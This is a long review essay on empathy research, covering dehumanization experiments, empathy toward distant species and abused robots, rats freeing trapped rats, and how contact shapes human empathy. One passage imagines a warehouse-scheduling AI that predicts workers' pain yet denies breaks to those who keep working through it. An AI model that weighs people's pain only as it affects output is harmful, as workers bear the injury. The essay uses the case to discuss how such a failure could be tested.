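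The psychologist Paul Bloom takes a similar view in his essay *The Root of All Cruelty?* It draws on a book by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai, who argue that people often commit violence because they think it is right, rather than from cold calculation or a loss of self-control. The psychologist Harriet Over has pointed out that propagandists call their targets traitors and criminals as well as vermin, and only a human can be a traitor.

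In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this idea in five experiments. They separated harm done for gain from harm done because the victim seems to deserve it. A robber who shoots a man for his wallet would be just as happy if the man handed it over, whereas an avenger wants his victim to suffer. Rai and colleagues predicted that seeing less mind in a victim would make people more willing to harm for gain, but not more willing to harm as punishment. They measured dehumanization by how far participants thought the victim could plan, feel pain, love and hate.

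In one experiment, 101 Americans rated how much they approved of military drone strikes. Among those who read about strikes that killed Iraqi civilians as a side effect, people who saw less mind in the civilians tended to approve more (a correlation of −0.34). Among those who read about strikes that killed ISIS terrorists, approval was not reliably related to how much mind they saw in the terrorists (a correlation of 0.11).

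In another study, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Half were told they would get $2 million for it, and the other half that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either just "a man" or a 29-year-old called John, who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. Participants rated how willing they were to do it from 1 to 7.

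| Reason to break his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Describing a potential victim as a person made people less willing to hurt him for money, but made no difference when they thought he deserved it. Another experiment tested whether imagining harm changes how much mind people see in the victim. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 then rated him as having less mind than did people who had imagined no harm. Imagining the pinprick as punishment for an evil stranger did not lower the ratings. When the evil stranger was asleep, people saw less mind in him to begin with, and imagining the punishment raised the ratings.

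The general pattern is plausible, but the individual results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper claims that the description's effect differs between the two reasons, but the thumb experiment didn't show a clear difference (p = 0.086). Calling "a man" a dehumanizing description is also a stretch, because it only leaves out details about him. People may just find it harder to hurt someone they know something about. The participants were American internet users who earned 25 cents each, and all the violence was imaginary.

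Other psychologists defended a larger role for dehumanization. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) respond in *Reply to Fincher et al* that these critics accept the finding about harm for gain but consider its definition of dehumanization too narrow, because it leaves out broader kinds that could drive moral violence. Rai and colleagues consider the narrow definition an advantage because it separates denying someone a mind from merely thinking badly of them, but they accept that it may miss something. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith holds that people can deny someone a human essence, and a list of mental abilities might not detect this. A perpetrator could then believe that his victims think and suffer as he does and still believe that they aren't really human.

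The slider results seem to support the defenders. People with larger gaps wanted revenge on all Muslims for a bombing more strongly, and wanting such revenge looks like moral violence. But the slider probably measures moral condemnation too. Americans who gave ISIS lower scores also tended to call its members savage, barbaric and lacking in morals. Anger at an attack may therefore both lower the score and create the wish for revenge, in which case the low score needn't have caused that wish.

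The evidence best supports the limited claim that seeing less mind in people makes it easier to harm them for some other purpose, or to ignore them while someone else does it, but that the desire to make them suffer usually has another source. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi propaganda comparing Jews to rats did less to increase Nazi officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy. Their experiments can't confirm this, but it would explain why regimes use such propaganda when the killers already hate their victims.

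### The same bodies on both sides

Having a similar body doesn't guarantee empathy. The stranger has the same thumb in every version of the story, and the versions differ in how much participants know about him and why they might hurt him. The Roma get hungry and cold just as other Hungarians do, and a Princeton student who was scanned would have the same body if he lost his home. But these studies can't show that having a similar body has no effect, because all the victims are human. People might still feel more for a homeless man than for a creature with no face.

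Revenge is a problem for the argument that embodied agents would care about one another because they can all be damaged. The argument requires an agent to recognise its own needs in others and respond by helping, but an avenger hurts his victim because he recognises that the victim can suffer.

A machine could fail people in a way that these measures wouldn't detect. Suppose a company trains a system to schedule warehouse shifts so that workers move as many parcels as possible. The system has to predict what the workers will do, including when their backs hurt. It learns that most slow down in the sixth hour because of the pain, and it schedules a break for them. It also learns that a few work through the pain at the same pace because they fear losing their jobs, and it schedules no break for them.

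This system doesn't deny anyone a mind. It models both the workers' pain and their plans, perhaps more accurately than a human manager would. But their pain affects its decisions only when it affects the parcels. In the traditional account, dehumanization matters in humans because it weakens an inhibition against doing harm. A system that never had this inhibition could harm people for gain without first thinking less of them. It would have no moral anger, though, so it wouldn't go out of its way to hurt anyone.

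Asking such a machine what it thinks of humans would therefore be a poor test. A language model could put every group at 100 on the slider, and rate every stranger as fully able to feel pain, without giving that pain any weight in what it does. A better test would offer the scheduling system two timetables that move the same number of parcels, one of which is easier on the workers' backs. If the system doesn't consistently choose the easier one, it gives their pain no weight of its own. If it does, engineers could make that timetable slower and see how many parcels the system will give up, much as experimenters measured how much food a monkey would forgo to avoid shocking another.

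## How human empathy falls off for distant animals and for robots

Every victim in the experiments on dehumanization had a human body. To find out how much the body itself matters, researchers need victims whose bodies differ from ours, preferably by varying amounts. Other species and robots both provide that range, and a robot's makers can decide how human it looks.

### Two photographs at a time

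For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre showed volunteers photographs of 52 species online: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. About 3,500 people took part, and the researchers analysed responses from 2,347 European adults who had answered consistently.

Each volunteer saw 22 pairs of photographs, with no names or descriptions, and chose one from each pair. About half chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better. The rest imagined that both organisms were in danger of death and chose which to save first. Miralles and colleagues call the first question empathy and the second compassion. The first is closest to cognitive empathy, but it measures people's confidence in their understanding, since nobody checked whether they were right. The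 second is about helping, but volunteers only imagined helping, without having to give anything up.

A species' score is the share of its appearances in which volunteers chose it. Suppose a beetle appears 1,000 times and volunteers choose it 300 times. Its score is 0.3. The scores are relative, so the average would be about 0.5 even if the volunteers cared very little about any of the species. A score of 0.3 doesn't mean that people feel 30% as much for a beetle as for a person.

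The researchers compared each species' empathy and compassion scores with how long ago its ancestors split from ours, which ranges from 6.7 million years for the chimpanzee to about 1,500 million for plants. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12 and fell steeply as this time increased. The relationship is curved, so a single correlation coefficient would describe it poorly. For our closest relatives, the fitted curve falls by about 0.12 per 100 million years for empathy and about 0.08 for compassion. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, so volunteers generally wanted to save the species that other volunteers thought they understood.

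Miralles and colleagues think the choice of whom to save also involves ethical views and knowledge. Volunteers' diets and pets affected whom they would save but had no clear effect on whom they thought they understood, which supports this. The researchers also claim that volunteers took longer to decide whom to save, but the times they report show the opposite. When the two species were equally distant from humans, volunteers took an average of 7.96 seconds to answer the empathy question (whom they understood) and 6.54 seconds to answer the compassion question (whom they would save).

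### Where the curve goes flat

Empathy scores fall as species become more distantly related to us, then level off for species whose ancestors split from ours more than about 611 million years ago (95% confidence interval 518 to 703 million). Beyond that point, volunteers didn't consistently favour the species more closely related to us.

The break comes roughly between the jawed vertebrates and the lampreys. Miralles and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people can find something to relate to in any animal with a front, a back and a head. Jellyfish, fungi and plants have none of these, so how distantly they are related to us makes little difference to volunteers. Some animals more closely related to us have lost this layout or changed it drastically, including starfish and their relatives, sea squirts, and shellfish such as scallops. They scored as low as the plants and fungi,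 which may have made the curve flatten earlier than it otherwise would.

These animals help separate the effect of relatedness from that of resemblance. A sea squirt is more closely related to us than a beetle is, but it looks like a small bag stuck to a rock, and its empathy score was among the lowest. A scallop and a cuttlefish are both molluscs, so they are equally distant from us, but only the cuttlefish has an obvious head and eyes. Volunteers saw only a photograph, so they must have been responding to what it showed or to what they already knew about the organism.

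A few species departed from the trend, mainly on the question of whom to save. The tick scored far below other species similarly distant from humans, perhaps because people loathe parasites. Danger alone can't explain the tick's low score, because the great white shark's compassion score was high for such a distant relative. The oak also scored well, although people presumably don't think they understand its emotions. Both the shark and the oak are large, and earlier research found that people prefer larger vertebrates. Miralles and colleagues also mention the oak's long life, symbolic importance and upright, vaguely human shape.

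### What evolutionary distance stands for

A correlation across species can't show that bodily likeness causes empathy, because many other things vary with likeness. A chimpanzee looks more like us than a carp does, but it also has a larger brain, looks after its young for years, and appears in more films. Any of these could explain why people feel more for it. The 52 species also aren't independent tests, because related animals inherit many of the same traits. And a higher empathy score may not be a bias, since people may read a chimpanzee's feelings more accurately than a carp's.

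Miralles and colleagues limited some of these influences by leaving domestic species and young animals out of their photographs and using less famous species where they could, such as a beluga instead of a bottlenose dolphin. The decline with distance therefore doesn't depend on pets or baby faces, though both may add to it in everyday life.

Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, reviews research on other possible explanations for the decline. He reports that people's pupils, skin and brains also tend to respond more strongly to suffering in mammals than in reptiles or insects, so the pattern isn't limited to what people say they understand. His main explanation is that some animals' signals are easier for humans to read. Mammals have facial muscles like ours, whereas most fish and reptiles can't move their faces much, and insects signal with antennae and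 scents. A fish could be in as much pain as a dog without showing it in a way people notice. Movement matters for the same reason, since slithering is hard to compare with walking.

On this account, an animal needs only a few readable signals to evoke empathy, even if its body is otherwise quite unlike ours. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly claims that simple cues, rather than similarity, trigger people's concern for animals.

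Round eyes and infant proportions also make an animal more appealing. People have bred dogs to keep these juvenile features and to follow a human's gaze or pointing finger. But people give little protection to many farm animals, even though these are also domesticated and depend on humans.

Beliefs about an animal's mind can affect people's empathy more than its appearance does. An octopus has eight arms and no bones, but people who see one solve a problem or play often come to care about it. Many people are disgusted by rats, even though rats have four limbs and a mammal's face. Ragusa concludes that intelligence, social life and readable communication often matter more than evolutionary closeness. He also reports that learning about a less popular species' abilities or ecological role can change people's responses within a single session. Bodily likeness can't explain that change, because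 the animal's body stays the same. His review doesn't establish how large such changes are or how long they last.

People can feel more empathy for animals than for other people. Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues (2021), in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?*, showed 163 Italian students seven two-second clips in which a person pushed or threw something. After each clip, the students rated what they imagined the victim felt, which tests cognitive empathy. A lower first number in the table means they thought the victim was unhappier.

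| Victim | Unhappy (1) to happy (9) | Relaxed (1) to activated (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Four-legged robot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Humanoid robot | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Wheeled robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |

In an earlier analysis, Mattiassi and colleagues found that the students also felt sorrier for the cat than for the man. If empathy depended only on bodily likeness, they would have felt sorriest for the man. The students thought the cat had the least control over what was happening to it, so its helplessness may explain the result. But the clips also showed different actions, and pushing a cat with a foot may be crueller than shoving a man who can shove back.

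### A knife and a robot's hand

With robots, researchers can change the victim while keeping the rest of the scene almost the same. In Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues' *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, 14 people lay in a brain scanner and watched videos of someone treating a human, a robot or an object affectionately or violently. The robot was a small green dinosaur. According to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the human wore green and the object was a green box, so the robot's colour didn't set it apart.

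IEEE Spectrum's *Brain scans show humans feel for robots* reports that viewers had similar activity in brain regions involved in emotion when they watched affection towards a human and towards a robot. Violence also produced similar activity, but with differences that suggested more concern for the human. The researchers had expected much weaker responses to the robot. With only 14 viewers, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

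*Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment closer to the needle experiments. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students looking at photographs of human and robot hands. Some photographs showed a painful event, such as a knife cutting a finger, and others showed a harmless version, with the blade a short distance away. The harmless photographs served as the baseline, as the cotton swab had in the needle experiments.

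From 500 to 650 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, painful scenes produced a larger response than harmless ones for both human and robot hands. From 350 to 500 milliseconds, the effect was clear only for human hands, and Suzuki and colleagues suggest that students found it harder to take a robot's perspective. But a direct comparison of the two effects fell short of significance (p = 0.079), so they may not differ. The difference was much clearer from 300 to 350 milliseconds (p < 0.001), when pain changed the response to human hands but not to robot hands. That difference may reflect how strange it looks when a knife cuts a robot, in which case it is weak evidence about empathy.

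The cut raised the students' ratings of the hand's pain and of their own discomfort, and these increases were also larger for human hands. The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a gripper without fingers. Suzuki and colleagues recommend testing one.

In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of ten human and ten robot faces so that a needle pierced the skin or cracked the casing. Thirty-nine students rated how much pain each face was in, with and without the needle. They rated human faces higher in both cases, and the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for humans and robots. The students may therefore have thought that humans feel more in general, but that the needle was as painful for a robot as for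 a human.

Chin and colleagues also measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex and found no difference between responses to humans and robots. This is weak evidence that people respond to both equally, because responses to a face with a needle in it and an untouched face didn't differ either.

Current robots don't feel pain, so people's reactions to them may not count as empathy. Malinowska (2021) argues in *Can I Feel Your Pain?* that they do, because people respond to the state that a robot expresses. She points out that researchers often use photographs of actors pretending to be in pain, and nobody concludes that the viewers lack empathy. The comparison is imperfect because an actor can feel pain, even if he isn't in pain at the time. Still, a person who knows that a robot feels nothing may be upset. One viewer of a robot losing its legs wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it."

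### Whether a more human look draws more empathy

Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008), in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, found that people empathized more with mistreated robots that looked human than with mechanical-looking ones. Later results mostly agree that people empathize less with machines that look like neither people nor animals. The students in Mattiassi's study imagined that the wheeled robot felt about as much as the smartphone. But they didn't favour the humanoid over the four-legged robot, so a robot may only need to look like a living creature to receive more empathy.

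The viewer who felt bad for the robot was one of 201 people in an experiment reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the idea that robots make people uneasy when they look almost human. Each participant watched someone abuse one of three robots while software tracked the participant's face through a webcam.

| Robot | What happened to it | Anger viewers reported | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
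|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | A person broke its legs one by one | 3.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | People kicked and pushed it over | 4.19 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | People hit, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported about equal anger over the two-legged robot and the humanoid, and less over the spider. They found the two-legged robot the eeriest, and Yang and colleagues conclude that eeriness increases the urge to protect a robot. The facial result supports this only weakly. Viewers of the two-legged robot averaged less than half an angry expression each, so a few expressive people could have produced the peak.

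The videos also differed in more than the robots' bodies. The spider arguably suffered the worst damage, which makes viewers' low anger more striking, but some of them thought they were watching an engineering test of how it coped with shorter legs. Anger is also not the same as empathy, since someone can condemn an abuser without feeling anything for the machine. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people clips of identical abuse towards a human and a robot and found no significant difference in how immoral people thought the abuse was.

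It is less clear what happens when a robot looks almost exactly like a person. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, an overview of brain research, describes an apparent reversal in which people found a nearly human android less empathetic than a more machine-like robot. However, people were judging the robot's own empathy rather than reporting how much they felt for it.

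In an experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people expected to feel less comfortable with the person in a picture when researchers described that same person as a perfectly humanlike robot rather than a human. The average comfort rating was 5.67 for the supposed robot and 7.01 for the human. Imperfectly humanlike robots scored 4.30. Comfort isn't empathy, but the comparison separates the effect of appearance from the effect of belief. Malinowska argues that people also empathize more with robots they have come to see as members of their group.

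A robot's behaviour can also change how people respond to it, even when its body stays the same. Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people videos of robots and suggest that humanlike abilities do more than looks to make a robot seem to have a mind, though looks may attract more compassion. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments at Radboud University in which people could either shake a robot or do a boring task. Most were willing to shake the robot when it was silent, but they chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. They put up with boredom to avoid shaking it, though they may have done so only to avoid the noise.

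Familiarity may matter too. The students in Mattiassi's study rated from 1 to 6 how sorry they felt for each victim, and those who used a robot vacuum cleaner felt sorrier for the wheeled robot than those who didn't (2.0 against 1.34). Using one may have made them more sympathetic, or people who like robots may be more likely to use one.

### Which way the empathy runs

*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review from December 2025, covers empathy for robots and empathy that people receive from them. It begins with HitchBOT, a robot whose destruction upset people around the world. Like the experiments with knives and needles, the research on receiving empathy measures human reactions, in this case to robots that seem to empathize with people.

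None of this can establish how a robot would respond to a human. People's empathy may fall with distance because evolution and upbringing have made them good at reading faces like their own, and a robot would have had neither. Its makers might train it on thousands of hours of video of human faces and none of broken machines. It could then detect a person's wince more easily than a failing motor in an identical robot.

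## Rats that free trapped rats: familiarity against genetic likeness

Nearly everyone grows up among humans, so researchers can't easily test in people whether upbringing matters more than bodily likeness. With rats, they can have one strain raise another strain's pup and see which strain the pup helps as an adult.

### A door that opens from outside

Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a rat in a small arena with another rat shut in a clear plastic tube. Slits in the tube let the two rats see, smell and touch each other. The door opened only from outside, and the free rat could push it open with its snout. The researchers did not train the free rat to open the door or reward it with food. If the door was still shut after 40 minutes, they opened it halfway, and both rats stayed in the arena for the rest of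 the hour. They repeated this daily for 12 days and called a rat an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

The test measures an act of help, but the free rat gives up little except time. The free rats were all male Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rats, also male, were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which have a cape of black fur. Rats of the same strain share ancestors but aren't genetically identical.

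| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Its Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Long-Evans strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A Long-Evans cagemate, for at least two weeks | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A Long-Evans rat for two weeks, then a Sprague-Dawley | Long-Evans strangers | 8 of 12 |
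| A Long-Evans foster family, from birth | Long-Evans strangers | 5 of 8 |
| A Long-Evans foster family, from birth | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 1 of 8 |

Rats freed strangers of their own strain about as often as they freed cagemates, so they didn't need to know the trapped rat to free it. They rarely freed strangers of the Long-Evans strain, perhaps because they preferred their own strain or because they had never lived with any other.

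Most rats freed a trapped Long-Evans rat after sharing a cage with it for two weeks, so a different coat and different genes didn't prevent helping. Rats that had lived with one Long-Evans rat also freed Long-Evans strangers, so they applied what they had learnt from their companion to others of its strain. Rats might still have an inborn preference for their own strain and learn to help others as well.

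### Raised by another strain

To test for an inborn preference, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues moved newborn Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters. After about a week, they left only one Sprague-Dawley male in each litter. He grew up with a Long-Evans mother and littermates, and after weaning shared a cage with a foster brother. They tested him at two months old. If rats are born preferring their own strain, or judge others by comparing them with their own bodies, the fostered rats should have freed Sprague-Dawley strangers. Only one of eight did, while five of eight freed Long-Evans strangers.

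Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the groups, using a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few animals. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12. The table also contains a stronger comparison, in which all the rats, free and trapped, were Sprague-Dawleys. Ten of the 12 raised normally freed trapped strangers, but only one of the eight fostered rats did, and the exact test gives about 0.005.

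However, fostering may also have made the rats more anxious, which might have made them less likely to open the door for any rat. The fostered rats spent more time in the corners of an open arena, a sign of anxiety. Those that became openers did so around the eighth day, while other rats did so between the fourth and fifth. Comparing fostered rats with each other avoids this problem, but the statistical evidence from that comparison is weaker. A larger experiment that included pups fostered by their own strain would show what fostering does by itself.

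Only one fostered rat freed Sprague-Dawley strangers. It had spent 11 days with another Sprague-Dawley pup, longer than any other fostered rat, and was the only one to have spent any such time with its eyes open. This fits the idea that familiarity matters, but the evidence comes from a single rat.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that a fostered rat's lifelong familiarity with its own white fur and smell was not enough to make it help rats of its own strain. An animal could sort others by comparing them with itself or with its companions. The two methods usually give the same answer, because social animals tend to live with relatives. An animal that helps whoever resembles its companions would therefore usually help kin, even if it can't detect kinship. The fostered rats suggest that rats compare others with their companions. The companions don't have to be ones the rat grew up with,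 because the rats that spent two weeks with a Long-Evans cagemate were already past weaning when they met.

### Registering distress without helping

In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021) repeated the test and looked at the rats' brains. Six of eight rats became openers for a cagemate of their own strain, and none of eight did for a Long-Evans stranger. The trapped rats in the two groups differed in both strain and familiarity, so this result alone can't show which mattered.

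On the last day, the researchers latched the door so no rat could open it. They then measured c-Fos, a protein that marks recently active nerve cells, in 84 brain regions. Compared with untested rats, the tested rats had more activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, the regions that researchers measured in the needle experiments, no matter which rat was in the tube. They had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in seeking rewards, only when the trapped rat was a cagemate. The nucleus accumbens was also the only region where activity correlated with how often a rat had opened the door.

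Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats respond to an outsider's distress even when they don't help. If so, insula activity poorly predicts whether a rat will help, and the same may be true of people.

The accumbens result is harder to interpret. It could reflect a wish to help, the prospect of company, or frustration at a door that used to open. The researchers also recorded accumbens activity directly in eight other rats. Activity rose as these rats approached a trapped stranger of their own strain, even before they had learnt to open the door, which makes frustration less likely. It didn't rise when they approached a Long-Evans stranger, but the researchers recorded only five sessions with Long-Evans rats, compared with 83 with Sprague-Dawleys.

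### Adolescents that free outsiders

Young rats don't need to have lived with a strain to help it. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) tested 32-day-old Sprague-Dawleys that had never met a Long-Evans rat. Six of eight consistently freed Long-Evans strangers from the tube. None of the 16 adults did, although some of them came from the 2021 experiment, so the adult result isn't entirely new evidence.

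The adolescents could tell the two strains apart, so they weren't helping outsiders by mistake. After release, they mostly play-fought with cagemates, but they sniffed Long-Evans strangers and rarely played with them. Breton and colleagues suggest that adolescents may be more interested than adults in any other rat, or may feel less threatened by a stranger. Breton and colleagues didn't test adolescents with strangers of their own strain, and they tested the adolescents after the adults rather than at the same time.

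Only four of 13 adolescents consistently freed their own cagemates, compared with six of eight that freed outsiders. This difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08), so it doesn't show that young rats prefer outsiders. But part of the accumbens was more active in adolescents with a trapped cagemate than in those with a trapped outsider, even though they freed cagemates less often, so accumbens activity can't simply measure willingness to help. Breton and colleagues think the adolescents wanted to free their cagemates but were worse at learning how, perhaps because the cagemate's distress affected them too strongly.

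Rats thus seem to become reluctant to free outsiders as they grow up. Familiarity may overcome this reluctance without being what first makes them want to help.

### What a stranger's presence does to pain

One possible cause of the reluctance is stress. In *Reducing Social Stress Elicits Emotional Contagion of Pain*, Martin and colleagues (2015) tested mice and students alone or in pairs. The mice received an injection of dilute acetic acid in the belly, which makes them writhe. Two cagemates in pain together showed more pain than mice tested alone, but two strangers didn't. Martin and colleagues treat the increase as emotional contagion. Strangers given drugs that blocked the production or action of stress hormones showed the increase too.

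McGill Reporter's *The secret of empathy* describes the human version. Students put an arm in ice-cold water and rated the pain. They rated it higher when sitting across from a friend doing the same than when alone, but a stranger made no difference. Ratings did rise among strangers who had taken metyrapone, a drug that blocks the production of stress hormones, and among strangers who had played the video game *Rock Band* together for 15 minutes. Playing it alone had no such effect.

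These results separate familiarity from bodily likeness more clearly than the needle experiments did, because an undergraduate's friend may look no more like her than a stranger does. They also suggest that strangers have the capacity for contagion but stress suppresses it.

Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues (2020), in *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, traced the effect in mice to part of the prefrontal cortex. Blocking stress hormone receptors there made strangers respond to each other's pain as cagemates do, and infusing a stress hormone prevented contagion between cagemates. Among strangers, only male mice lack contagion. Lidhar and colleagues suspect this is because males are wary of attack, since female laboratory mice rarely fight.

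These studies don't measure help, and they measure the sharing of another's pain only indirectly. A male mouse might feel just as much pain beside a stranger but hide it from a possible attacker. Lidhar and colleagues describe the effect as a suppression of pain behaviour, and found that strangers showed more signs of pain on a hotplate once they were alone again. A student may also be more willing to admit pain in front of a friend.

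Stress might still help explain the trapped-rat results. In the 2014 experiment, adults that didn't become openers fought more with the other rat after it got out. A rat that expects a fight has a reason to leave the door shut, whatever it feels about the other's distress. Sharing a cage for two weeks might then encourage rats to open the door mainly by removing fear rather than creating affection.

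### Company or concern

A rat might also free another just to have someone to play with. Charron, Talbot and colleagues (2024), in *In search of prosociality in rodents*, support this view with an experiment in which rats chose to play with a free rat rather than release a trapped one in the next compartment. Habit or curiosity may contribute too. According to *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had practised freeing another rat kept opening the box when it was empty. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to their interest in the tube.

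Other experiments are hard to explain by a wish for company alone. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* cites one in which rats opened a door for a rat stuck in a pool of water, but not for a rat in the same pool when it was dry. Both rats offered company, but only the one in water was in distress. A struggling rat may attract more attention, but that doesn't make a wish for company a better explanation.

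The same paper reports that rats given a drug to reduce anxiety still opened the tube for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate. They could still work the door, so perhaps they were no longer upset enough to free the cagemate. This may be compatible with the finding that blocking stress hormones increases contagion, because the drugs may have acted on different kinds of stress. Fear of a stranger could suppress a response to the stranger's pain, while some distress at a cagemate's trouble may lead a rat to help. The drug result would then be evidence of affective empathy, but it wouldn't establish sympathy, since a rat may open the door only to end its own discomfort.

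Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door of a tube before the test. The rats opened it more often and faster when a cagemate was inside than when the tube was empty, so habit alone doesn't explain why they opened it.

Most of the literature can't settle the question. Of the 80 rodent studies that Charron and colleagues reviewed, 37 used helping tasks. The reward was social contact in 22 of these and a mix of contact and food in six, and only three had no reward. Only four of the 80 studies compared strains, and three examined familiarity. For 65 of the 80, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the people assessing the results knew which group each animal was in.

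A newer experiment, *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, tests both the similarity bias and the objection that rats free others for company. The released rat escaped into a separate part of the arena, behind a clear divider with holes. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate of their own strain, and four of eight freed a Long-Evans stranger.

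Company therefore doesn't fully explain why rats free each other, although the rats could still see and smell each other through the divider. More surprisingly, the bias against the unfamiliar strain almost disappeared. With eight rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias, but in 2021 the same comparison without a divider gave six of eight rats against none of eight. Adults may free an outsider as long as they don't have to share the arena with him afterwards. If so, the original test partly measured whom a rat was willing to be near, and living with another strain changed that willingness more than it changed whose distress the rat cared about.

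### A machine raised among humans

Adult male rats seem to help those that resemble rats they have lived with, at least when deciding which rats to release into a shared space. This is evidence against the idea that an animal must use its own body as the standard for deciding whom to help. But Long-Evans and Sprague-Dawley rats have the same squeaks, whiskers and postures, and none of these experiments trapped an animal of another species, such as a mouse or a lizard. They therefore don't show whether familiarity can make up for a difference as large as that between a human body and a robot's.

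The result would apply to a machine only if the machine already had a response to distress that familiarity could direct. The fostered rats presumably inherited such a response, and their upbringing affected which rats they helped. Without one, a robot could live with a family for ten years and still be like the warehouse scheduling system, which predicted workers' pain but gave it no weight in itself.

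A robot would also need the right kind of exposure to people. In the 2014 experiment, rats that met Long-Evans strangers every day for 12 days didn't become more likely to free them, but rats that lived with a Long-Evans rat for two weeks did. Nobody knows which part of living together mattered. It could have been the number of hours, sleeping huddled together, or learning that the other rat didn't bite. Thousands of hours of video might teach a robot to recognise people without having the effect that sharing a cage has on a rat.

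The robot would then have to extend its concern from the people it knew to people in general. The rats extended theirs from one Long-Evans companion to the whole strain, but the researchers don't know whether the rats relied on sight, smell, sound or touch. Suppose a care robot spends its first year with an elderly person who speaks slowly. It might come to care about humans, old people, or anyone who speaks slowly. To find out which, its makers would have to test it with other kinds of people, such as teenagers who speak quickly.

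Living together also might not make up for never having suffered in the same way. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, a review of rodent experiments, reports that animals that had been in pain themselves consoled unfamiliar animals sooner and for longer. *Why help others?*, another review, describes rats that helped sooner after being trapped themselves. However, *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found no such benefit, possibly because its rats were already opening the box on most trials. If past suffering does matter, a robot that cannot feel pain would lack an experience that even rats from an unfamiliar strain can share.

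If adult rats leave outsiders in the tube because they fear them, engineers could build a robot without that fear. The robot might then help strangers without first living with them, provided it already had some concern for them.

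## Whether contact and perspective-taking widen human empathy

Rats that had shared a cage with a rat of another strain later freed strangers of that strain. The human equivalent would be that people who have dealt with a few members of another group feel more empathy for the rest of that group. Most of the evidence on this is about brain responses or prejudice, and less is about how people treat outsiders afterwards.

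### Five francs to cancel a shock

In *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), Hein, Engelmann and colleagues introduced 40 young Swiss men to men of Swiss or Balkan descent who were secretly working for the researchers. People of Balkan descent are a large minority in Switzerland, and the participants had a worse first impression of the Balkan men than of the Swiss men.

Each participant first lay in a scanner and watched coloured symbols that showed when a Swiss or a Balkan man was getting a painful shock to the hand. Then the participant faced 20 shocks himself. Before each one, he saw another man choose between keeping five Swiss francs and giving them up to cancel the shock. The researchers arranged for the man to cancel 15 of the 20. They randomly assigned each participant a helper with either a typical Balkan name or a typical Swiss name. Finally, each participant watched the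 symbols again while a different Swiss man and a different Balkan man got the shocks.

Before the help, the left anterior insula responded more to the Swiss man's pain than to the Balkan man's in both groups. Afterwards, this response to a Balkan man's pain increased in men with a Balkan helper, while men with a Swiss helper showed no detectable change. The Balkan man in the last part of the experiment was a stranger, so the effect had spread from the helper to someone else in his group.

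Hein and colleagues explain this with a standard model of learning, in which people learn from the gap between what they expect and what happens (the prediction error). After each decision, the participant's expectation of the helper changes by

0.3 × (outcome − expectation)

Help counts as 54 and a refusal as 6, the highest and lowest possible scores on the first-impressions questionnaire. Each participant's own score is his starting expectation. Suppose one man starts at 30 for a Balkan helper and another starts at 40 for a Swiss one. The first act of help raises their expectations by 7.2 and 4.2 points. A second act by the Balkan helper adds only 5.0 points, because it is less of a surprise.

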